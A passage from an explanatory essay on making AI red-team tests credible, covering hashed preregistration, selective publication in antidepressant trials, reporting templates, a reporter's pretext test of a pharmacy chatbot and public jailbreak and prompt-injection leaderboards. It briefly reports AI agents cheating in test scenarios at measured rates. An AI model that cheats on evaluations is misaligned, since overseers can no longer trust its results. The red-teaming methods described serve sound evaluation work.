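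The pharmacy puts its plan in a file, calculates the file's hash and posts the hash in a public register that records the date. After the test, it publishes the file. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and if it matches the posted one, the plan existed on that date and nobody has changed it since. The file should also contain a long random number. Otherwise, someone could guess the wording of a short plan and check each guess by hashing it.

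The pharmacy can post a separate hash for the scripts, which lets it publish the plan and keep the scripts secret for later use. A verifier who sees the scripts in confidence can use the hash to check that they haven't changed since it was posted.

The pharmacy needs the log because a matching hash doesn't prove that it followed the plan. It could still post hashes of five plans, each with a different judge, and reveal only the one that gave the best result. To prevent that, the register has to list every hash under the pharmacy's name and require an outcome for each, even if the pharmacy abandoned the test.

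The pharmacy could also run the test first and register the plan afterwards. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, suggests letting reviewers see the plan at registration and require changes. Even a minor change will expose a team that has already run its test, because the team can't change what it has done. Reviewers can't comment on a plan if they see only its hash, so a pharmacy that wants to keep its plan secret would have to show it to at least one trusted outsider. *PREP-Eval* allows for this by letting evaluators register privately and share the plan with selected people.

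### The precedent of antidepressant trials

Medicine has long experience with trial registration and the effects of selective publication. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including unpublished ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records with the published literature for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

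| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) appeared to have positive results. The FDA judged 38 of 74 (51 per cent) positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the full set did. The researchers could not tell whether companies and authors had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

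Some negative trials were published as positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 trials including the original 74, found ten whose published reports left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. A red team could do something similar by changing the judge, or by measuring responses instead of campaigns, after seeing the results. Researchers detected the changes in the trial reports only because they could compare the articles with the FDA's reviews.

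The FDA's records let outsiders measure selective publication, though they did not prevent it. Later rules went further, requiring trials to be registered from 2005 and, under a 2007 law, results to be reported. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11 to 47 per cent, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved.

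The new rules may not explain all of this improvement, since the newer trials were few and typically about three times as large. But the remaining gaps suggest that registration matters. Five negative trials of the drug vilazodone were still unpublished, and the follow-up lists no public registry number for any of them.

AI developers don't have to give any regulator a complete file of their red-team tests. With a voluntary register, outsiders could check whether developers followed the plans they registered, but they would have no equivalent of the FDA's records for finding unregistered tests.

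### What a developer should report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, which a developer would complete once for each harm category and model. The main ones would look like this for the pharmacy's test:

| Entry | Carer test |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Disclosing a prescription to a supposed carer |
| Procedure | Fixed scripts |
| Trial unit | One conversation |
| Number of trials | 400 |
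| Failures | 0 |
| Correlation between versions of a script | 0.05 |
| Effective number of trials | 333 |
| Upper limit if trials were independent | 0.75% |
| Upper limit allowing for correlation | 0.82% |
| Strength of the evidence | Clean result 19 times as likely at a 0.1% harm rate as at 1% |
| Claim | Harm rate below 1% |

Other entries cover how closely the prompts resemble real use and whether the result holds for reworded prompts and new types of attack. In the last entry, the developer states whether the harm is too rare for any feasible test to rule out and, if so, what other evidence the developer relies on.

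The template has no entry for the judge's error rates, so the pharmacy would have to add its corrected limit of 0.91 per cent itself. It also has no entry for tests that the developer ran but did not report, so a supplier could complete every line truthfully while reporting only the one test in five that went well.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) covers both gaps with a longer checklist, drawn from 52 papers on AI evaluation. Its questions include whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, what legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and how the developer deals with the file-drawer risk. Another question covers cryptographic commitments, such as hashes of a non-public preregistration. Others cover the reliability of judges, whether graders knew which system they were grading, and when and why testers departed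 from the plan.

Outsiders usually can't check a developer's answer to the question about unreported tests. But a developer that answers "none" takes a bigger risk than one that doesn't answer, since a former employee or a court case might prove it wrong. The checklist is a draft for experts to revise, and the public website that Reuel and colleagues built doesn't collect answers to every item on it.

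The website combines published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them tests of ability rather than red-team exercises. Its field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some may still have been preregistered, because the site gathers most of its information automatically from sources that may not mention it. For 96.5 per cent of results, the site lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. Several organisations had reported the same measure in only 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the site's 5 per cent threshold.

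Developers will probably object to filling in a separate form for every kind of harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, partly addresses this. For some items, it accepts one general statement about a group of tests as covering each test in the group. The pharmacy's supplier could describe its judge once but would still have to give separate counts for carers, spouses and staff.

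### What a critic should publish

A reporter who has found one failure doesn't need 400 conversations or a statistician. She does need to publish enough for readers to see what she did. For the reporter who posed as a neighbour's carer, the minimum would be:

| Item | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Number of tries | 60 conversations over two days, one disclosure |
| Full transcript | All 42 messages, with the neighbour's name removed |
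| Version | The model name shown in the app, or "not shown" |
| Date | The day and time of the disclosure |
| Settings | Free account, new conversation, memory off |
| Comparison systems | The same messages sent to two rival chatbots, with both results |

These entries support the claim that the chatbot can disclose a prescription. If she wants to write that it does so often, she should decide on a number of runs, repeat the successful approach that many times with new wording, and report every run. She can also post a hash of her complete, unedited log on the day she finishes. If the pharmacy later accuses her of dropping inconvenient conversations, she can show the log to a neutral expert, who can confirm that she hasn't altered it since.

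### A public series with fixed measures

A buyer comparing models needs the same test run on each one. Gray Swan, the security firm that measured Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to prompt injection, began publishing such a series on 1 December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company says it runs each new release on the benchmarks and publishes every result, which would prevent a file-drawer effect within the series. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, and records changes in a dated log.

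The tracker resembles the two-stage procedure. Gray Swan first runs public competitions in which people attack models whose names are hidden, then tests models with the attacks they find. The relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

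Gray Swan publishes the counts and states that an attempt is one user message, so readers know what the rate measures. But the 5.7 million messages aren't independent trials, because people adapt each message to the last reply. Reusing competition attacks in benchmarks can also bias the results. An attack that won a prize by breaking one model may be unusually effective against that model, which would then look worse than a model that wasn't in the competition.

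Small differences between models in the tracker mean little. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tests AI agents for cheating in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. A single scenario could therefore easily account for the gap between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1 per cent, but the gap between Astra and Gemini is far too large to explain this way.

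Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises to those companies both safety training for models and evaluations with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The tracker's log also lists results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which apparently includes the firm's protection. The company has an independence policy, and fixed measures leave it less room to favour a customer. But while the test items stay private, only someone with access to them could check that it hasn't favoured one.

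A second series, presented in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage, because it can be compared with a particular attacker's budget.

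### Creativity, training, misuse and cost

The fixed plan applies only to the confirmatory stage, so it doesn't rule out the improvisation that makes red-teaming useful. Even in that stage, Carro and colleagues allow testers to change course or explore further as long as they disclose it. Testers can also register in two steps. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes this for researchers who build statistical models, because fixing every choice at the start can be needlessly restrictive. The researchers commit to the problem, the data and the measures first, and to the remaining choices just before they open the test data. A red team could likewise fix its definition of harm before exploration and its scripts afterwards.

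Fixed scripts still can't imitate an attacker who adapts. To imitate one, the plan has to specify the procedure instead of the exact wording, as GAO did when it set a time limit and a stopping rule. Each campaign then counts as one trial, so the team will have few trials and needs a positive control to show that its campaigns usually break a flawed system.

Once a developer knows the prompts in a test, it can train on them, deliberately or not. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the prompts and control access to them. The pharmacy could also draw new scripts from its pool for every release and publish the old ones. But a developer that sees several batches may learn what the whole pool is like, so someone has to keep adding new scripts to it.

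Publishing the plan, the counts and the hash gives an attacker very little, and if the subject is dangerous, the testers can give the prompts to a verifier instead of publishing them. But a plan can reveal something, since a test aimed at one pretext suggests that the pretext has worked before. The pharmacy can publish the plan's hash and withhold the plan itself until the supplier has fixed the fault.

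Cost is a more serious problem. In the carer test, 500 chatbot conversations are cheap, and most of the expense is people's time. If two pharmacists each spend three minutes on each of the 200 validation transcripts, that takes 20 hours. A small company could afford this for a few kinds of harm. But for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, Kaur's figure rises from 299 independent trials to 29,956, which only a large organisation could manage for many categories. Smaller teams can make narrower claims or share a pool of scripts. Carro and colleagues expect their protocol to be most useful to small and medium-sized teams, which often lack an established way of testing.

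Paperwork is another drawback. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, partly because they had to enter the same information several times, so their website fills in what it can automatically. Developers could also resist completing Kaur's 22 entries unless testing software produces most of them.

### What testers have tried so far

No published red-team exercise appears to have combined all these steps, though people have tried several of them separately. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration. They have applied their own protocol only to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so nobody yet knows how much it would change a test planned with it from the start.

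*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, registered its analysis plan and lists its departures from that plan. It states that the plan was registered before the preprint, which is weaker than showing that it was registered before the data were collected, the order that matters in a red-team test.

| Part of the procedure | Status |
|---|---|
| Open exploration | Common practice |
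| Registered plans | In use at the UK AI Security Institute, rare elsewhere |
| Hashes of secret plans | Proposed for AI evaluation |
| Positive controls | Laboratories build them but seldom report the results |
| Judges checked against human labels | Several studies, not yet routine |
| Kaur's template | Proposed |
| Evaluation Cards | Website running, checklist still a draft |
| Fixed public series | Running at Gray Swan and FAR.AI |
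| Second team following the same registered plan | Proposed |
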